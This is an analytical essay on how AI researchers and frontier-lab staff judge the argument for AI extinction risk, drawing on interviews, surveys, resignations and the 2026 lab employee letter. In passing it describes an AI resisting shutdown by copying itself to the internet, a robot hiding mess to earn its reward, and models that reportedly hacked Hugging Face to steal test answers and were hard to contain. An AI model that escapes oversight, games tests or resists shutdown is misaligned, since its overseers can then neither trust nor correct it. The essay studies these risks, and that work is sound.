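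These are fair summaries of two premises, that goals are hard to set and that different goals lead to the same means. They don't involve malice or robots. They cover power less well, since a misleading memo falls far short of defeating humanity. Each question also combines two claims, and a researcher could accept one without the other. When Gates put the shutdown argument to the audience at the talk, one person replied, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger."

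### How many accepted the arguments?

| | Alignment argument | Shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an opinion | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Did both, at least | 18 | 15 |

The analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, even if they also called it invalid. Of the 95 people who gave an opinion on the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. That means at most 37 people, or 39 per cent, accepted it without ever rejecting it. For the shutdown argument, the figure is at most 40 people, or 44 per cent.

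Some of those who did both may have changed their minds, since Gates often argued back. Others may have accepted only half of the claim. The tagging was also rough, as one person did most of it and Gates didn't check every tag. In the talk, which used interim results, Gates said researchers were much less willing to accept the shutdown argument than the alignment argument, but the final counts for the two arguments are almost the same.

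Even on the generous count, about 40 per cent never accepted the argument, though they had just heard a reasonable version of it from somebody ready to defend it. Their doubts can't all come from having heard only versions that resemble film plots.

Interviewees who already knew the subject were only somewhat more sympathetic, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of doubt. Of all the interviewees, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Among the 57 or so who had never heard of alignment, 30, or slightly over half, called the alignment argument valid. Among those who had heard of it, a little over 60 per cent did. Gates's later analysis, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, describes the link between earlier exposure and sympathy as weak but fairly robust.

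Having heard the word "alignment" is a poor measure of knowing the argument, and Gates said that some of these people couldn't have defined it. The link could also run the other way, because people who already find the subject plausible are more likely to read about it. Still, a gap of about ten percentage points is small. The computer vision researchers fit the ignorance explanation better, because they were the least likely to have heard of AI safety and the most likely to reject the alignment argument, but there were only 14 of them.

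A better predictor was whether researchers thought AGI would ever happen. Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point that it would, and Gates calls this belief "approximately a prerequisite" for being concerned. A person who thinks nobody will build such a system has no reason to worry about its goals. This also means much of the disagreement was about the first premise of the full argument.

When Gates published the first 11 interviews in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* in May 2022, one reader commented that many AI researchers knew the arguments well and had often read some of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that most of the larger sample hadn't thought much about the world fifty years ahead or heard of alignment. The 11 transcripts included the five recommended researchers, who had thought about these questions unusually hard. Anyone who reads only the published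 conversations with senior people will therefore overestimate how familiar the field was with the argument.

### What the doubters objected to

The commonest objections to the alignment argument were that normal AI development would solve the problem, that humans aren't aligned with each other either, that developers would test systems before releasing them, that nobody would design the objective that way, and that alignment needn't be perfect. Against the shutdown argument, researchers mostly said that nobody would choose such an objective, or that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Sorted by what they target, the objections look like this:

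| What some researchers said | What it targets |
|---|---|
| "This is not a Terminator situation" | The film version |
| AI won't become conscious | A caricature, since no premise mentions consciousness |
| Human intelligence is special, or AI would need a body | The premise that people will build such capable systems |
| AGI is too far off to prepare for | The timing, and so whether to work on the risk now |
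| Nobody would design the objective that way | The premise that goals are hard to set |
| Developers will test it first | The same premise |
| People could physically stop it | The premise about power |
| Misuse is a bigger problem | No premise: it is about priorities |

This sorting only illustrates the kinds of objection. It doesn't show how many people raised each one, and the same words can express different thoughts. For example, a researcher who says that AI won't be conscious may believe that only a conscious being can have goals. That would be an objection to a premise, though the argument uses "goal" in a sense that doesn't require consciousness. Gates steered people away from discussing consciousness because an AI system could be dangerous without it, so some of them may never have had the chance to explain what they meant.

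The Terminator remark is ambiguous too. Gates found that researchers were often frustrated with the public's view of AI and encountered a lot of frightened talk about it. A researcher who complains about this may still go on to make a serious objection. The tags record mentions of paperclips in only six interviews, although the taggers didn't mark such remarks systematically.

A weak objection can still address a premise that the argument actually contains. Some researchers suggested not telling the AI that people can shut it down. Gates answered that a system able to operate in the real world would work this out. Others thought that people could physically stop the AI, and Gates replied that it might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. These objections may fail, but the people who raised them had understood that the AI would have a reason to resist being shut down.

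Several researchers said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Gates agreed that somebody in the 1950s could have done little about alignment without knowing about deep learning, and said it would probably be right to wait if AGI were 300 years away. This is Ng's original objection about Mars, and both sides could see that they disagreed about when AGI will arrive.

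*Interview with cvgig* (2022), one of the published transcripts, shows that a researcher who calls the argument "valid" may have a different problem in mind. The interviewee was a computational neuroscientist who had heard of AI safety but not of AI alignment. Asked about the alignment argument, they answered, "Oh, I completely agree." But their main reason was that a society or a company could never agree on what the objective should be, which is a different problem from getting a system to adopt an objective that everyone has agreed on. Gates pointed out that the alignment problem could arise even with a single person.

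On the shutdown argument, the neuroscientist said the danger was "very dependent on the objective function that you select", and thought it ridiculous to make an AI chief executive maximise profit instead of people's happiness. Bostrom's electrode example is meant to show that "make people happy" would not be safe either. Yet the neuroscientist also saw that simple objectives go badly wrong in large systems, and the example cited was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, so in this case science fiction made a researcher take the argument more seriously.

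This person had not acted mainly because they thought general AI was more than fifty years away. They said they would need convincing that the field was heading towards an existential risk in the next few years. Until then, working on the risk was "something to get to eventually". Researchers like this accept most of the argument but carry on as before, so a survey that recorded only their priorities would make them look like sceptics.

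Another interviewee questioned whether a language model like GPT-3 could pursue a goal at all, because it had learned from so many people's writing that it seemed to have many personalities. If one of them wanted to kill everybody, the interviewee asked, how far would the others "interfere with its ability to create and execute plans"? This is a good objection to the premise about agents with goals, and it is based on a real system. It is less reassuring about later systems, because developers have a commercial reason to make them stick to a plan.

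A short dismissal doesn't show that the speaker has heard only a caricature. Gates interviewed Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, who agreed to be named. Littman had explained his doubts five years earlier, in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). He thought people would probably build machines as smart as humans eventually, but not for a very long time, and that work on the long-term risk wasn't valuable. In *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast episode from Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, he said, "Programs are not in charge, they're programs." A listener might easily think he had never heard the argument, though he had discussed it at length at least twice.

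### What does "a lasting effect" mean?

In July 2022, five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 per cent) said yes, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had caused them to do something new at work.

This is a striking result for a single conversation. Even if all four people who didn't reply had said no, the figure would still be 49 per cent. The bigger problem is that people who agreed to spend an hour discussing the future of AI with a stranger may be more open to new ideas than those who ignored the email.

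The answers were also self-reported, and Gates asked only for a yes or no, not which beliefs had changed, by how much or in which direction. A researcher who came away thinking the argument was worse than expected could truthfully answer yes. Among those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of the rest. Perhaps the doubters had more room to change their minds, or perhaps they just found the discussion interesting.

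Gates was openly worried about AI risk, and a researcher who had enjoyed the conversation might say yes out of politeness. Gates thought that rapport affected how open the researcher was, whatever the quality of the arguments, and that being noticeably friendly had helped. An interviewer who doubted the risk might have got different answers to the same questions.

Gates also asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said they had. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. But those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later, which suggests that they weren't just being polite in their later answers. The twelve who did something new at work are harder to explain, since none had told Gates they were interested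 in working on alignment.

### What did researchers think outsiders got wrong?

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how much of people's concern about AI was due to misunderstandings, and what the main misunderstandings were. It asked the first question again in 2023. In 2016, 118 people answered that question, and most thought the concern was largely due to misunderstandings. Seventy-four people described the misunderstandings in their own words.

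Grace (2017) wanted to know whether the researchers were accusing her or only the people who "put pictures of Terminator on everything". The question didn't make this clear, because it covered both Russell's worry about badly stated objectives and reporters' worries about killer sex robots. She decided that some complaints probably did apply to people like her, including those about the idea that AI would rule over or fight people.

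The most common complaints seemed to Grace to express one view. In this view, AI looks impressive in a few examples, but those examples are a large part of what it can do, and it often fails when the task changes slightly. Nobody knows how to make general AI, the researchers thought, and even building a machine that could get by as a rat would be wildly ambitious. Grace took this seriously because she thought it would be shocking if she understood the state of AI better than the people building it. She concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had supposed. She may have conceded too much, since many of those researchers were surprised by what language models could do a few years later.

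Grace also suspected that the researchers had misunderstood the disagreement. She thought many of them took it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades before it happens, so they assumed that people who were worried expected dangerous AI soon. If she was right, this caricature is about timing rather than robots. It adds "soon" to the first premise, as Etzioni did in 2016, and researchers could refute it using real knowledge of their field. Grace called this only a weak impression, and the survey can't confirm it because nobody asked the researchers when they thought the worried people expected AGI.

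### Researchers who used to dismiss the risk

In *Facing AI extinction*, published in *New Scientist* in April 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger gave his account of why researchers in his field didn't worry that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown. He knew the argument before 2012 but assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about it. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and worked on specific tasks like driving instead. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, although in Krueger's experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

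Krueger's account supports the idea that caricature matters, but it is one person's impression, and he was arguing for more concern. He doesn't report how many colleagues knew the argument or what they said when they heard it. He himself had met a serious form of the argument, not a caricature, and set it aside because he trusted other people to have an answer.

Krueger's own short version of the argument would also be easy for a doubter to attack. He begins with humans outcompeting other species, which is close to the claim about intelligent species that Richards and colleagues rebutted with the example of Devonian plants. His other, better example is a system that would almost certainly bring its owner enormous wealth and power, but carried a 1 per cent risk of getting loose and wiping out humanity. Krueger thinks many people might use it anyway. If 70 people each took that risk independently,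 the chance that at least one system escaped would be about one in two.

Bengio knew more than a caricature of the argument when he dismissed the risk. He read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and says he understood the argument intellectually. That year he also joined the Facebook debate between Russell and LeCun. But in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls that he hadn't taken in what the argument meant for his own career and kept feeling good about his work while "somehow looking the other way".

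He had reasons at the time, and he thinks many AI researchers still hold them. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also thought that if future systems were going to work quite differently, nobody could design safety measures for them yet. Most of these objections are about timing, and none depends on misunderstanding Russell's argument.

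Bengio changed his mind mostly because of ChatGPT, not because he heard a better explanation of the argument. When it came out, he first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He changed his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He started reading more about AI safety only after that, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

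Bengio also gives a psychological reason. He says people look for comforting arguments because they want to believe that their work does good and find it painful to think it might contribute to a disaster. He may be right about himself, but people tend to remember a change of mind as tidier than it was, and someone who now thinks the danger is real will naturally look for a flaw in his earlier lack of concern. Bengio says that biases probably affect his present views too, and asks people on both sides to look for the feelings behind their certainty.

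### Trusting that things will go well

Bensinger of MIRI has a rival explanation. He doesn't think most machine learning researchers have a detailed case against the risk, good or bad. He thinks many haven't given it much thought, while others see some reasons to worry and some not to, and end up moderately concerned. In his view, they start by assuming that everything will go well and see no need to change anything until the evidence against that is overwhelming.

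He describes four habits of thought behind this. Researchers try to make cautious predictions when they should be making cautious decisions. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes light traffic, while a cautious engineer designs the bridge for far more traffic than anyone expects. Researchers also wait for a clear alarm that may never come, each staying calm because everyone else looks calm. They treat AGI as an ordinary machine learning system, even if they would never say it will be one. Human extinction also feels so abstract to them that they discuss it without the horror they would feel at a child's illness.

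Bensinger's main evidence is that researchers seemed to him less concerned in public than in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, where nearly half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Gates's interviews also give him some support, since many of the researchers thought that someone else, such as the government or the leading companies, was dealing with the problem or would do so in time. The most common objection to the alignment argument, that normal progress will solve the problem, could easily come from the trust he describes. It could equally be a considered view, because companies do have to fix systems that misbehave before anyone will buy them. To tell which it is, an interviewer would need to ask what part of normal progress would solve alignment.

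One reader objected that Bensinger was taking the survey numbers too literally, since a researcher can type "10 per cent" into a form without having a settled belief behind it. On this view, many researchers distrust abstract arguments about things nobody has observed, and they don't seriously consider extinction as an outcome. Such distrust applies to abstract arguments on any subject, and it can be reasonable, because a long chain of plausible steps often leads to a false conclusion. It would also help explain why the researchers Gates and Burns tested in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* preferred technical readings to philosophical ones.

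Bensinger thinks disaster is very likely, so other people's calm looks to him like a mistake that needs a psychological explanation. A doubter could just as well ask for a psychological explanation of his alarm. But his account and the reader's agree that correcting a researcher's picture of the argument might change very little if the researcher doesn't think such arguments are a good enough reason to act. Krueger's account leaves this out.

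## What do people inside the leading AI labs believe, and do they say it in public?

People who took AI risk seriously helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff at these companies have therefore had more chances than most researchers to hear the full argument, so when they doubt it, caricatures such as Terminator jokes are unlikely to be the reason. Their beliefs are hard to observe because they have employers, shares and reputations to think about, and most of what outsiders know comes from the few who chose to speak.

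### Cleaning robots

In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which restated part of the argument in engineering terms. Their main example is a robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up instead of cleaning it. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use habits it learned in the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Its owners also can't practically check everything it does.

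These examples illustrate the premise that goals are hard to set, but leave out the premise about power. The paper still passes the dropped-premise test, because Amodei and his co-authors concluded only that badly designed systems will cause accidents. They thought people could discuss accidents without bringing in superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Engineers could now work on the problem without taking a position on extinction, and a researcher could agree with the whole paper and still find the rest of the argument ridiculous.

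The paper's mild wording is a poor guide to what its writers feared. At least three of the six (Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman) have since signed a public call for tools to control the pace of AI development. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes a fourth, Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". They may have grown more worried as AI improved enormously over the ten years since the paper, or they may already have been worried in 2016 and picked an example that their colleagues wouldn't laugh at.

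### Doomers, Boomers and a bunker

The journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff for the book *Empire of AI* (2025). She describes two camps at the company: the Doomers, who feared that AI might destroy humanity but were often helping to build it, and the Boomers, who wanted to build and release it quickly. Both camps expected AI to become enormously powerful, and Hao argues that both used this expectation to justify keeping control of the technology themselves.

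In one of Hao's stories, from the summer of 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told a group of new researchers that the company would build a bunker before it released AGI. Sutskever's reason was that governments would badly want the technology and the scientists would need protection. He was afraid of people, though the story would be easy to retell as one about fear of robots.

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities of the AI safety community, namely online forums and career advice, forecasting, technical research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and that members of the community then spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The career advice matters most here because someone who finds the argument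 for AI risk convincing on a forum may be advised to work at a lab. Some of the concern inside the labs therefore probably arrived with the people they hired. The concern may still be correct, but agreement among safety staff is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

Few sources record what lab staff believed in those years. Hao's book covers one company and depends on people who were willing to talk. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", as The Hill reported. The DeepMind safety team's written opinions from 2022 are a rare record of where lab staff disagreed. The biggest gap is the views of engineers who heard the arguments in the 2010s and weren't persuaded. Nobody seems to have interviewed them, and their memories in any interview now would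 be coloured by what has happened since.

### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to a systematic study. It is based on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

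Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said that it would make every other risk worse, and 17 feared that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it, which is the argument from recursive self-improvement. Most of the 20 didn't have a particular disaster in mind.

The 20 out of 25 figure is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The team invited 182 people. It found some by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. Participants heard at the start that Krueger, who has long argued for more concern, was supervising the project. They then spent most of an hour discussing automated AI research before anyone asked how it compared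 with other risks.

People can also call something a grave risk without expecting it to happen. Sixteen of the 25 expressed some doubt that progress would become explosive, though only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. So at least 11 people put automated research among the gravest risks and also doubted that it would make progress explosive. A survey with one question would have recorded only their worry or only their doubt.

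Academics doubted explosive growth more than lab researchers did. Most researchers at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work by improving what already exists, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One PhD student objected to the argument itself, without drawing on the films, saying that language models wouldn't produce really new ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will matter.

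The two groups also differed in what they could comfortably say. Everyone at a frontier lab reported regular conversations about AI improving itself, and one researcher was impressed that the company's leaders raised the subject themselves. A PhD student said that academics may see anyone who raises such scenarios as "a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of the culture: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Ridicule may therefore keep some academics quiet. In a lab whose chief executive likes to talk about an intelligence explosion, staff may instead find it awkward to say that it won't happen, but Field and colleagues report nothing on that.

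"Though it is mocked, the term singularity is good," said one frontier-lab researcher, who compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, past which nobody can see. The researcher couldn't picture the world after someone had built a system that rapidly improved itself. This researcher knew about the mockery and wasn't put off by the caricature, but interviews with lab staff can't show whether it deterred other people from applying to work at a lab.

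*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports three explanations that interviewees gave for the split: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the labs, people at the labs have repeatedly seen their systems beat expectations, and the labs answer to investors, who reward exaggeration. The first two are hard to separate without asking people what they believed before they joined. The four former lab researchers offer a small clue, because they had seen the same progress up close and still held mixed views about how clear the path was.

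### What 1,300 signatures mean

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. On 28 July, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, with support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to Allwork.Space. The signers warned that AI progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

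The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August. The names include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, but also a recruiter and an account executive, so these are lab employees and not only researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough calculation by Andrew Trask of how much of each company signed on the first day:

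| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Ninety per cent of Anthropic's staff and 97 per cent of OpenAI's didn't sign the letter. Some of them will have missed it, some will have disliked signing things, and some will have disagreed. At Anthropic, the share of staff who agreed with the request could therefore be anything from a tenth to nearly everyone. The gap between the companies is a little more informative, though it could just as easily reflect how the organisers publicised the letter as what staff think.

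The signers didn't all hold the same view either, and seventy of them left comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic said that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". But Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes were good but the risk of catastrophe was still worth taking seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a careless attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted somebody to plan it properly. An anonymous signer at Meta thought people had exaggerated the models' hacking skills.

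The letter's wording made this range possible. It never uses the word "extinction", and its first sentence is about a "dramatically better future" that is "not guaranteed". Soares of MIRI called this soft-pedalling. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapse, its engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising the commute. Mowshowitz also regretted the first sentence, but he defended the vagueness elsewhere in the letter as deliberate and correct, because fewer people would have signed a plainer version.

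Soares's point about bridges is reasonable, but the letter was a compromise among people who disagree, and Hadfield and Kratzer could hardly have signed the version he wanted. As a result, readers can't tell from a signature whether a lab employee expects to die or expects things to go well.

### "To sound sensible"

One signer, Jacob Coxon, had spent about three years working on the early stages of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but told him privately that they were afraid (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

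Insiders had resigned with warnings before. In February, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) described several people leaving AI companies or going public with their fears. This time, people who still worked at the labs agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years.

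The replies mostly support Coxon's claim about what people believe, rather than his claim that senior people soften their words when they talk to journalists. Hubinger's opening, "Jacob is correct here", might cover both claims, but the rest of his reply was only about the danger. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, and Anna Wang, who had moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, also vouched for what their colleagues believed. The main evidence for the second claim is still Coxon's own account of private conversations, and he named nobody.

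Even the claim about belief is weaker than it sounds, because someone can earnestly believe that AI could kill everyone whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 60 per cent. Coxon's own view is at the higher end. He told the BBC that failing to slow down soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). The colleagues he described might not put it so strongly.

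Some journalists overlooked these differences. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presents nine experts "warning it could kill us all very soon". One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know what probability he gave to "literal extinction", though he called the pace of development terrifying and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. The headline replaced his serious worry with a more extreme one, whereas Coxon had complained that insiders make themselves sound milder than they are.

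### How big is the gap between private and public?

Lab leaders have publicly acknowledged that AI might cause extinction. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Anthropic also planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it sold shares to the public, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Companies list remote risks in disclosures to investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows only that Anthropic was willing to mention the risk publicly.

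If there is a gap between what people in the labs believe and what they say in public, it must be in how likely they think the disaster is, how soon they expect it and how frightened they are. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used careful language in his essay "An Alien Mind", published two days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This is a striking thing for a chief scientist to publish about his own industry, but it includes no probability and no mention of anyone dying, and he could have written it whether he put the risk at 1 per cent or at 40. He also called racing ahead no matter what "absurd" for anyone who has taken in the stakes, without saying what the stakes were.

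In September the safety nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonies by current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind. In one of them Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded" and that nobody knew whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead". Nanda and Hubinger both kept their jobs while saying this openly, at least at the time, so the labs don't silence everybody.

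Participants said in their testimonies that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If that is right, a researcher who wants a promotion has a reason to keep quiet or sound relaxed, even without a confidentiality agreement or a disapproving manager. Coxon also said that people want to sound sensible. A researcher who has seen colleagues laugh at the paperclip story may say "loss of control" instead of "everyone dies", much as Amodei and his co-authors chose an office robot as their example in 2016.

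### Which staff are the most worried?

Insiders disagree about where in the labs the concern is greatest. Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first". At OpenAI, "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as CTech quoted him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) left out the "many" and attributed the failing to OpenAI's staff in general. Marks compared ranks and wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

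Coxon and Marks could both be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of senior staff and 60 per cent of junior staff at Anthropic are very worried, compared with 50 and 20 per cent at OpenAI. Then concern rises with seniority at both companies, and most people at OpenAI still haven't taken in the stakes. Neither man published real figures. Coxon had also spent only four months at Anthropic, and Marks may know his own company much better than its rivals.

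Marks's claim is harder to reconcile with a later report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), for which Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models were so hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier labs said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

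In Marks's post the most senior people are the most worried, but in Mills's story they are out of touch. The two accounts may describe different people, since "senior" could mean experienced researchers in the post and chief executives in the story. Executives could also be worried but carry on because they expect a less careful rival to win if they stop, and to their employees that might look like not understanding. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. It is also possible that one of the accounts is wrong.

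Two dozen sources are enough for a news story, but LinkedIn listed about 16,000 people at the two companies in July. Mills's sources described their colleagues as well as themselves, so their accounts cover more than two dozen people, but "many employees" could mean a few hundred or most of the staff. The companies didn't deny the worry. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

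The models' recent achievements also contributed to the alarm in November. In 2025 the PhD student in Field's study had doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas. By the time of Mills's report, a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lab staff see such results first, which is a good reason to listen to them about what AI can do, but a weaker reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk. Those estimates also depend on politics, other companies and how a system far beyond the present ones would behave.

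### Is it marketing?

VandeHei and Allen report a common suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, because the companies are preparing to sell shares and a warning that their product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings more bluntly, calling them a "doom loop". Like "doomer", that phrase describes the mood of the people giving the warnings and doesn't address their argument.

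The marketing theory does not easily explain Coxon. He left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, and told an interviewer that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is an unlikely way to raise its share price. Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, and that the fear was "not galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo's staff asked whether he would really do so once Anthropic's share sale brought in billions. That is a fair question, though Thomas had offered to give up the money in exchange for safety, and nobody was offering him that exchange.

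The theory may well be right that talk of extinction can be good for business, but the evidence is mostly against its claim that the people who talk this way don't mean it. A year before Coxon resigned, the researchers in Field's study expressed similar worries anonymously, so neither they nor their employers could get any credit for it. Employees may also be sincere even when their worries help market the company.

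People at the labs can be sincere and still overestimate the risk, if labs recruit those who already believe that AI will soon be enormously powerful and they spend all day with others who believe it too. In the same way, researchers in a university department where everybody is a sceptic can sincerely underestimate it.

Alex Bores, a New York politician who follows AI closely, makes the complaint more useful by comparing what companies say in public with what they pay lobbyists to do. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. Bores's comparison is a good test of a company's commitment, but not of what its researchers believe, since they don't direct the lobbying.

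### The people who haven't posted

Some researchers inside the labs doubt the AI risk argument. LeCun dismissed it for most of his about twelve years at Facebook, later Meta. In Field's study, one frontier-lab researcher objected to an "all or nothing view" in which somebody suddenly gets self-improvement working, and expected gradual change that people could watch as it happened. Another opposed fixed limits on automated AI research because AI might reach such a threshold without it being that "big of a deal". Both had thought about the scenario at work and expected it to go differently, and neither was repeating a caricature.

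People who signed the July letter sometimes publish evidence for the other side. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter on an experiment in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers (Clark, *Import AI 467*). The papers' human authors graded the results and rejected both, because the agents did the engineering well but contributed nothing new. Clark wrote that this lack of creativity might delay fully automated AI research. In the same issue, he explained why the letter mattered.

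Most doubters have less reason to speak publicly than LeCun had. An engineer who thinks the talk of extinction is overblown gains little by contradicting a popular colleague on social media, and no journalist will write a story about an Anthropic employee who is fairly relaxed about AI risk. Many of the people who do speak, including Hubinger, Marks, Nanda, Turner and Ceron Uribe, work or worked on safety. Safety work attracts people who are already worried, and it consists of looking for things that go wrong.

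Public statements could give a misleading picture of what a lab's staff believe. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 staff, 100 work on safety. Eighty of the safety staff and 90 of the others put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent, for a total of 170 people, or 17 per cent of the lab. If only worried people post about the subject, and the safety staff post far more often than the rest, readers will see posts from dozens of worried researchers and conclude that nearly everyone there is worried. The share at a real lab might be much higher than 17 per cent, but public statements alone would look much the same.

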